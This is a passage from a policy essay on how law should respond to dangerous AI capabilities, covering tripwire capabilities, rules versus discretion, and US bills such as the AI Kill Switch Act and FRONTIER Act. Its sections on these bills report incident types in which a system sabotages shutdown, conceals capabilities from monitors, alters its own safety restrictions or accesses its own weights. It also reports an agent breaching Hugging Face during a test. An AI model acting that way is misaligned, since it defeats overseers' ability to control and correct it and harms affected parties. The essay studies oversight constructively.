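
If the example were written into a statute, it would be an automatic restriction, the fifth degree of binding, but somebody would still have to judge whether the test results showed that the tripwire was near and whether the testers had tried hard enough.

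In 2024, Karnofsky thought it was probably too early for law to prescribe specific commitments, and he did not ask for such a statute. He sketched a sequence in which companies would experiment for a year or two, industry standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation might be possible after about two years. Those two years ended in September 2026. By then California had made companies' own commitments enforceable and Illinois had passed an audit requirement, but both laws let companies decide which capabilities to treat as dangerous.

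### Choosing the capabilities

In his December paper, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five tests of a good tripwire:

- There is a plausible account of how the capability would harm society.
- The risk is hard to reduce. If a cheap measure would deal with it, developers should take the measure now instead of promising to take it later.
- Without safeguards, the damage could be very high. Karnofsky looked for a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
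- The description is exact enough to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within about a year.
- The capability might arrive relatively soon.

The damage test excludes many capabilities. A model that was very good at fraud might not meet it, because banks would see the early cases and improve their defences before losses grew too large. Limit evals are for when models pass every easy test. If a model also passes the hardest practical test, no further test can offer reassurance, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability.

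He arrived at six candidates.

| Capability | Karnofsky's view of the damage | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Trillions of dollars are plausible | Amateurs attempt a safe task of equal difficulty with the model's help |
| Raising moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team | Possibly much worse than a natural pandemic | People with some expertise attempt tasks that normally need the best experts |
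| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Hard to quantify; it includes damage to the legitimacy of elections | Persuasion experts build an AI campaign and compare it with existing methods in a randomised trial |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Hard to estimate; a weaker case than for weapons | Hackers of ordinary state-programme skill attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
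| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws | Tens of billions of dollars a year are plausible; also a weaker case | Security researchers use the model, and testers measure how many more flaws they find |
| Automating AI research, or greatly speeding it up | Speculative, but extreme | The model does the work of AI researchers, and developers watch for faster progress than in 2022–2024 |

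Karnofsky called the list a sketch. He drew it from conversations with company teams, the British and American AI safety institutes and outside experts, and he and his collaborators made only rough estimates of the damage. Anthropic's Mythos now looks close to the fifth capability, although Karnofsky's description is based on how much a model speeds up the discovery of flaws, not how many it finds.

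His list is more definite about the capabilities than about the responses. For weapons, he wants secure storage and reliable refusals. For hacking, he suggests an intensive assessment, before wide release, of whether the model helps attackers more than defenders. For persuasion, he thinks the best response might even be to let everyone use the model, since a ban would leave it to people who ignore bans. A legislature that wanted to fix the response in advance could follow him fairly closely on weapons. On hacking and persuasion, his advice is closer to a compulsory review.

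### Why decide before the event

The main political argument is that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on what should trigger a response. Someone who expects a weapons-capable model next year and someone who expects none for decades can support the same commitment, because the first expects it to bring safeguards soon and the second expects it to require little beyond some testing. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their demand that developers prove their systems safe. Weak models are easy to prove safe, so a sceptic who thinks models will stay weak has little to fear from the demand. A condition based on capability also exempts harmless models, however much compute was used to train them.

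The agreement may break down during drafting, because a badly chosen test could stop a harmless model and sceptics therefore have good reason to fight over the wording. Karnofsky also accepts that some people will reject the compromise. Some think the danger is so great and so close that no test could be cautious enough, and others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh a technology's costs and benefits in advance. The veto of SB 1047 is poor evidence about whether the agreement would hold, because that bill relied on compute and the word "unreasonable", not on a named capability.

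A second argument is that fixing the response in advance gives companies reason to prepare early. Preventing theft by a foreign intelligence service, or getting a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably, can take long preparation and even new inventions, so a company that waits until its model is finished starts too late. If it has promised to have the safeguards ready, it can estimate when the capability will arrive and work backwards to decide whom to hire and when. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that its security and other teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting the company's next safety level in time. This is the company's own account, but it describes work begun before the need arose. Companies might also compete to build better safeguards if they could not release powerful models without them.

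A company will prepare on this scale only if it believes that the rule will still apply when its model is ready. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why it may not believe this. A government's best plan today may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, even if the government's aims have not changed, a problem called time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. But people know that once the houses are standing, a government that cares about their owners will pay, so they build and the government pays.

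The same thing can happen with a model. Suppose the hypothetical developer's model would bring the public $10 billion in benefits. It would also cause an expected $6 billion of damage without protection against hackers, or $1 billion with it. Protection costs $2 billion, and the developer must start on it a year before release. The government announces that it will block an unprotected model.

On 1 April the model is ready but the protection is missing. The public gets nothing if the official in charge blocks the release and gains $4 billion on balance if she allows it, so she allows it. The developer foresaw this a year earlier and didn't spend the $2 billion that protection would have cost. If a statute had required her to block any release without protection, the developer would have paid for it to reach the market, and the gain would have been $7 billion after that cost.

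The official in this example makes the best choice open to her on the day, and she is neither weak nor corrupt, but the outcome is worse because everyone knew what she would choose. A fixed rule improves the outcome by changing what the developer does during the year before. However, if the developer tried and failed to build the protection, the statute would still block the model, and the public would lose the $4 billion.

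If the expected damage were $15 billion, a well-informed official would block the release even without a binding rule. The argument from time inconsistency is therefore strongest for models that look worth releasing despite their dangers. Lobbying is a separate reason to bind an official, since a company may persuade her to allow even a model expected to cause $15 billion in damage.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were slow and difficult to change. They suggested that new rules might take effect only after a two-year delay, so that nobody could rewrite one to suit immediate circumstances. California's rule on safety frameworks does nearly the opposite, since it lets a company change its framework first and publish the change later.

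Karnofsky comes close to this argument when he describes if-then commitments as a way to get safeguards in place "even when doing so would be very costly". But he does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also suggests that early promises include an escape clause, which would let a company abandon its commitments if a rival that had made none was close to building a more capable model. Anthropic has kept a similar option. Such a clause is reasonable protection for a company acting alone, but it weakens the promise by releasing the company when the pressure to break it is greatest. A national law could hold every developer in a country to the same condition, but only an international agreement could also bind their foreign rivals.

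### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that takes up part of the idea. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have the Department of Energy set up a testing program within 90 days. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data, weights and other technical details. A developer that did not comply could not release the system, either commercially or by publishing its weights, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

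Unlike the state laws, the bill gives officials a direct way to examine a model before its release. Testers would look for signs that a system might escape human control, deceive its designers, help a foreign adversary or threaten critical infrastructure. They would have to try at least as hard to defeat a model's safeguards as real attackers are likely to.

The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, including one that dropped compute altogether, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Like an ordinary bill, the resolution would have to pass both chambers and then get the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In practice, the Secretary could only make suggestions, much like California's Department of Technology. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*,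 note that Heim and Koessler favoured revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months, and that the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and SB 1047 all delegated the task to an executive body. The senators' arrangement makes it hard for a Secretary to raise the threshold as a favour to industry, but it also makes it hard to lower the threshold when developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute.

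The bill fixes what happens to a developer that stays out of the program, but not what happens after a bad test result. The program must give the developer a formal report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them, but the developer does not have to follow the recommendations. If the invented developer had joined and handed over everything officials asked for, it could release its model on 1 April even if the government's own testers had used the model to break into a well-defended network. On the five-degree scale, the bill's response is an automatic restriction when a developer refuses the tests and report-only when its model fails them.

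The sponsors presented the tests as a way to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with proposals for standards and licences, and update it every year. The program would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

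Biometric Update's trade-press report *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged the fine large enough to hurt even the biggest companies. That is doubtful if courts impose only the minimum. A full year of violation would cost at least $365 million, which would be ruinous for a company with $500 million in revenue, the states' threshold, but less than 2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. In the same report, Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said that testing before release was important but not enough, and urged lawmakers to add reporting of harmful events afterwards. The bill defines an "adverse AI incident" in detail, but only to tell testers what to look for, and no clause requires a company to report one.

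Some supporters wanted the bill to require disclosure earlier. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post by a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomed compulsory disclosure before release. Its author regretted that developers would not have to disclose anything before they trained a system or used it inside the company. The bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, so officials could perhaps ask for information at that stage. But they would first have to know about the run, and the bill does not require developers to report it.

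### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

A national law would not bind a developer abroad. Scholefield, Martin and Barten, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, propose a treaty that would bind foreign developers if both the United States and China joined. It would cover civilian and military models, whether companies or governments built them.

The treaty has two thresholds. The first is an amount of training compute above which models need oversight, which national AI safety institutes would set and revise. Earlier proposals for international agreements suggested figures from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, so a treaty could cover much smaller models than American law does. Public testers would examine each covered model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. The second threshold is unacceptable risk. If the institutes found that a model posed such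 a risk, the member states would have to ensure that its development paused.

The treaty is "conditional" because work on a very large model could continue if the institutes were satisfied that it was safe, whereas some other proposals would ban all training above a fixed amount of compute. It goes further than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill because a bad finding has a set consequence, and that consequence applies to development, before there is a model to release. Governments would have to act on a bad finding, but the institutes would still decide what counts as unacceptable, and the treaty would not require anyone to make such a finding.

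Under the proposed wording, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but a pause follows only if they determine that it does. This leaves a gap when an institute reaches neither conclusion, which could be common while tests remain unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that other researchers disagree about who should have the burden of proof. Some expect that governments will have to show a model is dangerous before anyone accepts a pause, while others want the developer to show that it is safe. A treaty that stopped every model not proven safe would be much stricter than one that stopped only models that testers had shown to be dangerous.

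Member states would enforce the agreement. To detect secret training, they would track sales of AI chips, require cloud companies to report how much compute their customers used, and inspect data centres. China has no official safety institute, though researchers have identified five Chinese bodies that together do similar work, so the members would first have to agree on whose findings counted. Scholefield and colleagues concede that the public and policymakers may act only after concrete harm, so they want incident reporting to begin before any treaty exists, hoping the reports will build support for one.

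### Its defenders in 2026

In a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They cited recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents had broken into public websites and systems. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also publicly warned about the companies' products that month, and Solender reports that the warnings revived several proposals from both parties. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut down an AI system. This would put the means of a response in place in advance, but a person would still decide at the time whether to use it.

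Support for the wider idea is harder to measure. Researchers still defend if-then commitments, as in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, but a company that publishes its own safety framework may oppose a statute that would take away its choice of threshold.

The bill's chances depended on leaders who did not share the senators' urgency. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled in September that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax.

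## The case for leaving the response to officials

A lawmaker can share Hawley and Blumenthal's alarm and still not want Congress to decide the government's response in advance. On 23 July 2026, members of both parties introduced two House bills that would let a cabinet secretary restrict or shut down a frontier model. Each bill defines when the secretary may use this power but does not require the secretary to use it. Representative Obernolte, who sponsored one of the bills, said that regulation had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

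### What a drafter cannot know

A threshold reflects what its drafters knew when they wrote it. The Biden administration chose 10^26 operations in 2023, when no model on the market had used that much. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will pass that figure by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Maldonado, writing about coverage thresholds, wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to keep the definition up to date. A statute that halted every model above 10^26 operations could halt hundreds by 2030 and still miss some dangerous ones.

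Thresholds based on capability stay useful longer, but they cover only the dangers people have thought of. None of the six capabilities on Karnofsky's 2024 list covers a model attacking a target that nobody chose for it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability.

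An official who decides after the report arrives can also consider facts that a statute's drafters did not foresee. When the invented developer reports its highest cyber-risk level on 1 March, the official might learn that it plans to sell the model only to forty security firms, which will use it to repair software. Or she might learn that a foreign model with the same skills has been free to download since January, so blocking this one would protect hardly anybody. A statute could make an exception for each of these facts, but only if its drafters had thought of them.

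A needless shutdown also does harm. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer said in September that more than a billion people regularly use the company's products, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A false alarm about a widely used model could interrupt work in hospitals, banks and software firms at the same time. Some customers would switch permanently to foreign suppliers, which might be less careful. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who wants a safety law, says in the same report that competition with China is the argument he hears against one. A three-day pause would do far less harm than a three-month one, however, so the risk of a false alarm is a stronger argument against permanent restrictions than against brief ones.

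Others argue that evidence should come before obligation. Newsom took this view in his veto message, and the tests available in 2026 give it some support. If Congress tied a compulsory response to a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing, officials would have to keep enforcing that response until Congress passed another law. With a discretionary power, they could stop relying on the test the next day. But the most convincing evidence of danger may be a disaster. Liccardo complained that Congress was repeating its mistake with social media, when it waited for documented harm before acting.

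### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about whether to settle questions in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow, analyzes the choice in economic terms. A rule fixes beforehand what people may do, as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour does. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterward what was excessive. A legislature that writes a rule does this work once, while courts that apply a standard repeat some of it in every case. Rules therefore take less work overall when similar cases come up often, and standards take less when cases are rare and unlike one another.

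Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a rule for dangerous models costs $30 million to write, mostly to develop a test and defend it in court, and $1 million to apply to each model. A standard costs $2 million to write, but experts spend $5 million judging each model from scratch. After n models, the rule has cost 30 + n million dollars and the standard 2 + 5n million, so the totals are equal at seven models. The standard would be $4 million cheaper if the rule went out of date after six models, but the rule would save $92 million if it lasted for 30.

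The small number of models above 10^26 operations in 2026 favours a standard for now. The growth that Maldonado describes would favour rules later, provided that somebody kept them accurate. But the choice should depend on how often officials have to make a given decision. Every covered model needs some testing before release, so a rule about testing would soon save more work than it took to write. Emergencies that might justify a shutdown should be much rarer, and they may have little in common.

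The effort of writing a law is trivial beside the harm of wrongly releasing or blocking a powerful model, so what people know when they decide matters more. Kaplow pointed out that a rule lets people know in advance what they must do. A driver can read a speed limit but has to guess what speed a court will call excessive. Similarly, under a standard, the hypothetical developer would have to guess a year ahead whether the government would insist on its $2 billion of protection. Kaplow also rejected the common view that rules are inherently cruder than standards, because a legislature can write a rule with as many exceptions as a court would consider. For frontier models, though, nobody yet knows which exceptions to write.

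Kaplow's argument supports standards, but a discretionary power goes further than a standard. A judge who finds that a driver's speed was excessive must hold the driver liable. Congress could likewise let the Commerce Secretary judge case by case whether a model was too dangerous, and still require the Secretary to restrict any model that was. A defender of the word "may" must also show that restricting a model that meets the condition is sometimes a mistake. That is plausible, because if thieves had already copied a model, for example, a shutdown might do little except take it away from people using it for defence.

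### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Lieu and Moran, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring companies to maintain the technical means to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut it down. The bill would cover any company that operates a system whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

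A covered company would have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The bill lists four kinds:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of one of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
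4. A loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind of incident requires any harm, and its thresholds are much lower than the state laws' 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth kind is so broad that it might cover trivial events. An AI office assistant that rearranged a customer's calendar without being asked has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. The definition works only because the Secretary can ignore trivial cases. If the bill required the Secretary to respond to every incident, its drafters would have to narrow the definition and would probably leave out some important incidents.

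When the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary "may order" the company to take proportionate action, ranging from suspending one account to a complete shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order remains in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is considered denied. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

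Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. At that rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days, although the department would first have to give it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The company faces firm deadlines and large fines once the Secretary has acted, but the Secretary has no deadline for deciding what to do about an incident report.

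The power also applies only after an incident. The hypothetical developer's report of 1 March describes a test result, so it would not allow the Secretary to issue an order before the release on 1 April.

A second difficulty is that the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This makes sense because testers deliberately provoke models into hiding things and resisting shutdown, and a company that had to report every such result might test less. But the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the test was no longer controlled once the agent had reached another company's servers. OpenAI's lawyers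 could reply that it was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

The text that Lieu's office published has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The exclusion shows how quickly a drafter's assumptions can go out of date, which is the main argument for leaving decisions to officials' judgement. It also shows that officials can't use that judgement if the condition for exercising it is too narrow. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems by regulation every year, but only Congress could change the definition of an incident.

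### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's bill comes from the Great American AI Act, their discussion draft of June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Saxena, the sponsors split the draft up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety provisions became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added a power to issue emergency orders.

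The bill covers every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It places its heaviest duties on "very large" developers, which over the previous three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each of these companies would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess its safety measures at least every six months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and receive incident reports. Unlike California's law, the bill counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody has been hurt.

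Under Section 8, the Secretary of Commerce "may issue" an order that suspends or restricts a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must first find that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and must put the facts and reasons in writing. The definition of catastrophic risk uses the state laws' casualty and damage figures for a single incident, and "imminent" means "present or impending". On a literal reading, a model that could cause such an incident presents the risk as soon as it exists, even if no attack is near. A court might instead apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent", which would make the power much narrower.

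In an emergency, the Secretary can start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to correct the problem first, but may skip this step if the danger is too close to allow it. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force. A final order requires the full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Violating an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

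Suppose the invented developer is very large. On 5 March its verifier concludes that its safety measures for the new model are inadequate and that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, by 8 March. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 15 March, the developer cannot release the model on 1 April. It has until 25 March to apply for a hearing, at which the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary must decide by 24 April, and the provisional order lapses on 29 April at the latest. A final order issued on 28 April would last until 27 July unless the Secretary renewed it.

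But the verifier makes its referral "for consideration of an emergency order", and the bill does not require the Secretary to issue one, hold a hearing or even reply. If the Secretary does nothing after 8 March, the bill does not stop the developer from releasing the model on 1 April.

The referral is compulsory, and verifiers have a strong reason to make it. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Smaller developers have no verifier and so no referral. Their incident reports go to the Under Secretary, who must review them but need not pass them on to the Secretary.

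There is a reasonable argument for the word "may" in Section 8. The finding of imminent catastrophic risk does not account for a model's benefits, so the Secretary can weigh them only when deciding whether to act. A strict duty to act would require the Secretary to restrict a model that posed a remote risk of disaster even if, for example, it was also protecting the electricity grid from attack. The Secretary can also limit an order to certain users or uses.

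The bill imposes some duties on the Secretary, but they mostly limit the use of the power. The Secretary must rescind an order once the risk has passed, and must answer a developer's request for rescission within 14 days. Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days. The Under Secretary may raise the compute and spending thresholds that determine whom the bill covers, but may not lower one that turns out to be too high, even though the sponsors want officials to use their judgement about emergencies.

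Section 8 also leaves the decision to one person. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule them, and no other federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a developer could argue that Section 8 invalidated a Homeland Security order meant to prevent a catastrophe, because the Kill Switch Act does not refer to Section 8.

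### Both bills at the end of 2026

Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats had elected Lieu chair of their caucus eight days earlier, and he wanted the bill passed before the new Congress met on 3 January.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of its sponsors, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

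On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the bill. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The revision would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. The revision's full text was not yet out on 29 November.

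*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. None of the reported changes would oblige the Secretary to act on a referral. They could still affect the government's response, because a state free to go beyond the federal rules might write a duty to respond into its own law.

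Any bill not passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count, but a president who opposes strict regulation can still veto their bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

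### The critics' reply

Critics of discretionary powers reply that these powers protect nobody if officials don't use them. Officials have reasons not to use them even when the danger is real. A Secretary who halts a model must defend the decision at a hearing, and perhaps in court, against a rich company and its customers, while one who ignores a referral has nothing similar to face unless a disaster follows. Outsiders also could not easily force a decision, because the US Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally presume that they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action.

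Section 8 makes inaction worse in one respect, because if the Commerce Secretary declines to act, no other federal official may restrict the model on the same ground. The office meant to advise the Secretary may also be weak, since the bill creates the post of Under Secretary but appropriates no money for it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. Employees, like any member of the public, could confidentially report a safety incident, but the bill does not protect them from being fired for it.

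Defenders of discretion can answer that a power may work without being used. A developer that knows the Secretary can halt its model has a reason to correct a problem when the notice arrives, or before, so the Secretary may never need to issue an order. This is a good answer if developers believe the Secretary would act. The hypothetical developer skipped $2 billion of protection because it correctly expected the official to give way.

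If the Secretary issues no orders, outsiders cannot tell whether companies respect the power or officials neglect it. Both bills require the Secretary to tell Congress about the orders issued, and the FRONTIER Act adds a report every six months on the use of the power. Neither requires a report on warnings on which the Secretary decided not to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who signed up to receive referrals might see the verifier's warning of 8 March, but Congress and the public might not learn of it until after the model had caused harm.

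## The case for an automatic review with an open outcome

The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary leave a verifier's warning unanswered. An automatic review would require a public answer, with reasons, by a fixed date, even if the decision was to do nothing.

An automatic review with an open outcome would give supporters of tripwire statutes a guarantee that somebody in authority deals with the report, while keeping the official's freedom to weigh facts that no drafter foresaw, which supporters of discretion want. Some people who study AI law already support the principle. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades countries' policies and gives its top mark for review and updating only to those with "triggers for review based on specific technological advancements". *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for review processes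 linked to risk and capability thresholds.

To turn the principle into a working rule, officials need a list of possible responses, agreed signs that trigger a review, people to measure those signs, and a state that can carry out the decision. Several proposals each supply some of these.

### A map from evidence to responses

In September 2024, days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). The paper argued that "highly committal" policy should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The researchers found no solid evidence behind the compute thresholds in Biden's order and the EU's AI Act. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, later helped write the California report.

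*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes that standard beside a post by Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Casado wanted to keep the existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what older technology already makes possible. The 2024 appeal also relies on marginal risk, but it asks researchers and policymakers to prepare a "blueprint" that maps possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. As with if-then commitments, the aim is for people who disagree about the risk to agree on the response.

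The appeal sets four milestones: a list of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policy measures, and finally the blueprint that joins them. For example, if a model finds software flaws faster than companies can repair them, an entry might list three measures the government should consider: giving defenders early access, limiting who may use the model, or delaying its release. Because the entry does not choose among these measures, it suits a review better than a tripwire statute. An official would start with three options that experts had already examined, and would have to explain her choice.

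Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described the blueprint as if-then commitments under another name. It argued that writing particular commitments into law was premature because nobody knew enough about which capabilities to look for or how to test for them. It also warned that if legislators waited until a model crossed a tripwire, passing a law might take another 24 months. An automatic review partly meets both concerns, since a legislature can set the procedure now and leave the choice of measure open.

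Bommasani and 19 co-authors developed the argument in *Science* in July 2025. In an interview about the paper, Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), he said that people had used the demand for evidence to "stymie governance." He wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence, for example by encouraging companies to have outsiders test their models before release and to publish how much time and access the testers had. Published reviews would also help by leaving a record for later officials and legislators. The 2024 appeal does not say who must consult the blueprint when one of its conditions is met, and a duty of review would settle that.

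### Signposts that reopen a decision

Flood planners have worked on a similar problem for longer. They must decide how high to build a dike without knowing how far the sea will rise. In 2001, Warren Walker, a policy analyst at Delft University of Technology, and his colleagues outlined a method that has since spread to airports, roads and water management. In *Adapt or Perish*, Walker (2015) explains that the method is for "deep uncertainty", in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely different futures are, or how to value the outcomes.

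The planners start by setting goals and choosing a basic plan. They then ask how the plan could fail and take some precautions at once. Next they choose "signposts", the quantities they will monitor, and set a "trigger" for each, the level at which they will act. (In AI law, a signpost is called a trigger variable and a trigger is called a threshold.) Finally they prepare the responses, which may include studies, engineering designs and financial plans, and keep them ready.

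Most triggers in Walker's method lead to prepared actions that keep the plan on course. If monitoring shows that the plan can no longer reach its goals, or the goals change, the planners reassess the whole plan. An automatic review is like this reassessment, while a tripwire statute is like a prepared action.

AI policy has reason to rely more on reassessment than flood planning does. A hacking test is a less direct measure of danger than a tide gauge, which measures the water that does the damage. Engineers also know roughly what a higher dike will do, while experts are less sure how well any given AI safeguard works.

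*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and colleagues, 2013) added the order of decisions to the method. It maps possible measures as routes, marks the conditions under which each would stop working, and shows which routes an early choice would leave open. The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no later review can recall them, whereas a release to forty security firms leaves every other option available. An official who is still unsure on the day of her deadline therefore has a reason to prefer the limited release.

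### Monitoring AI's part in AI research

A signpost is useful only if somebody measures it. In August 2026 Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill about one possible signpost, how much of the research that produces new AI systems is done by existing ones. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a press release from Whitesides's office, the sponsors argue that the government has no reliable way to see how fast companies are automating this research. They present the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

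The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, would give two tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST would assess trends in AI capabilities, including whether AI systems can do AI research without human help. It would also have to add conditions to its agreements to test frontier models before release. A developer that signed such an agreement would have to tell NIST, on request, how much it had used AI to build the model. That information could include any measure the company already kept, an estimate of how much of the work had no human review, and the method used to make the estimate. The tests would have to cover the model's ability to do AI research.

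Signing remains voluntary, so a company that disliked the new questions could refuse the agreement, and the government would then lose the safety tests as well. The bill also sets no level at which the trend should cause concern and no deadline for an assessment, and it does not require NIST to publish a decision or respond in any way.

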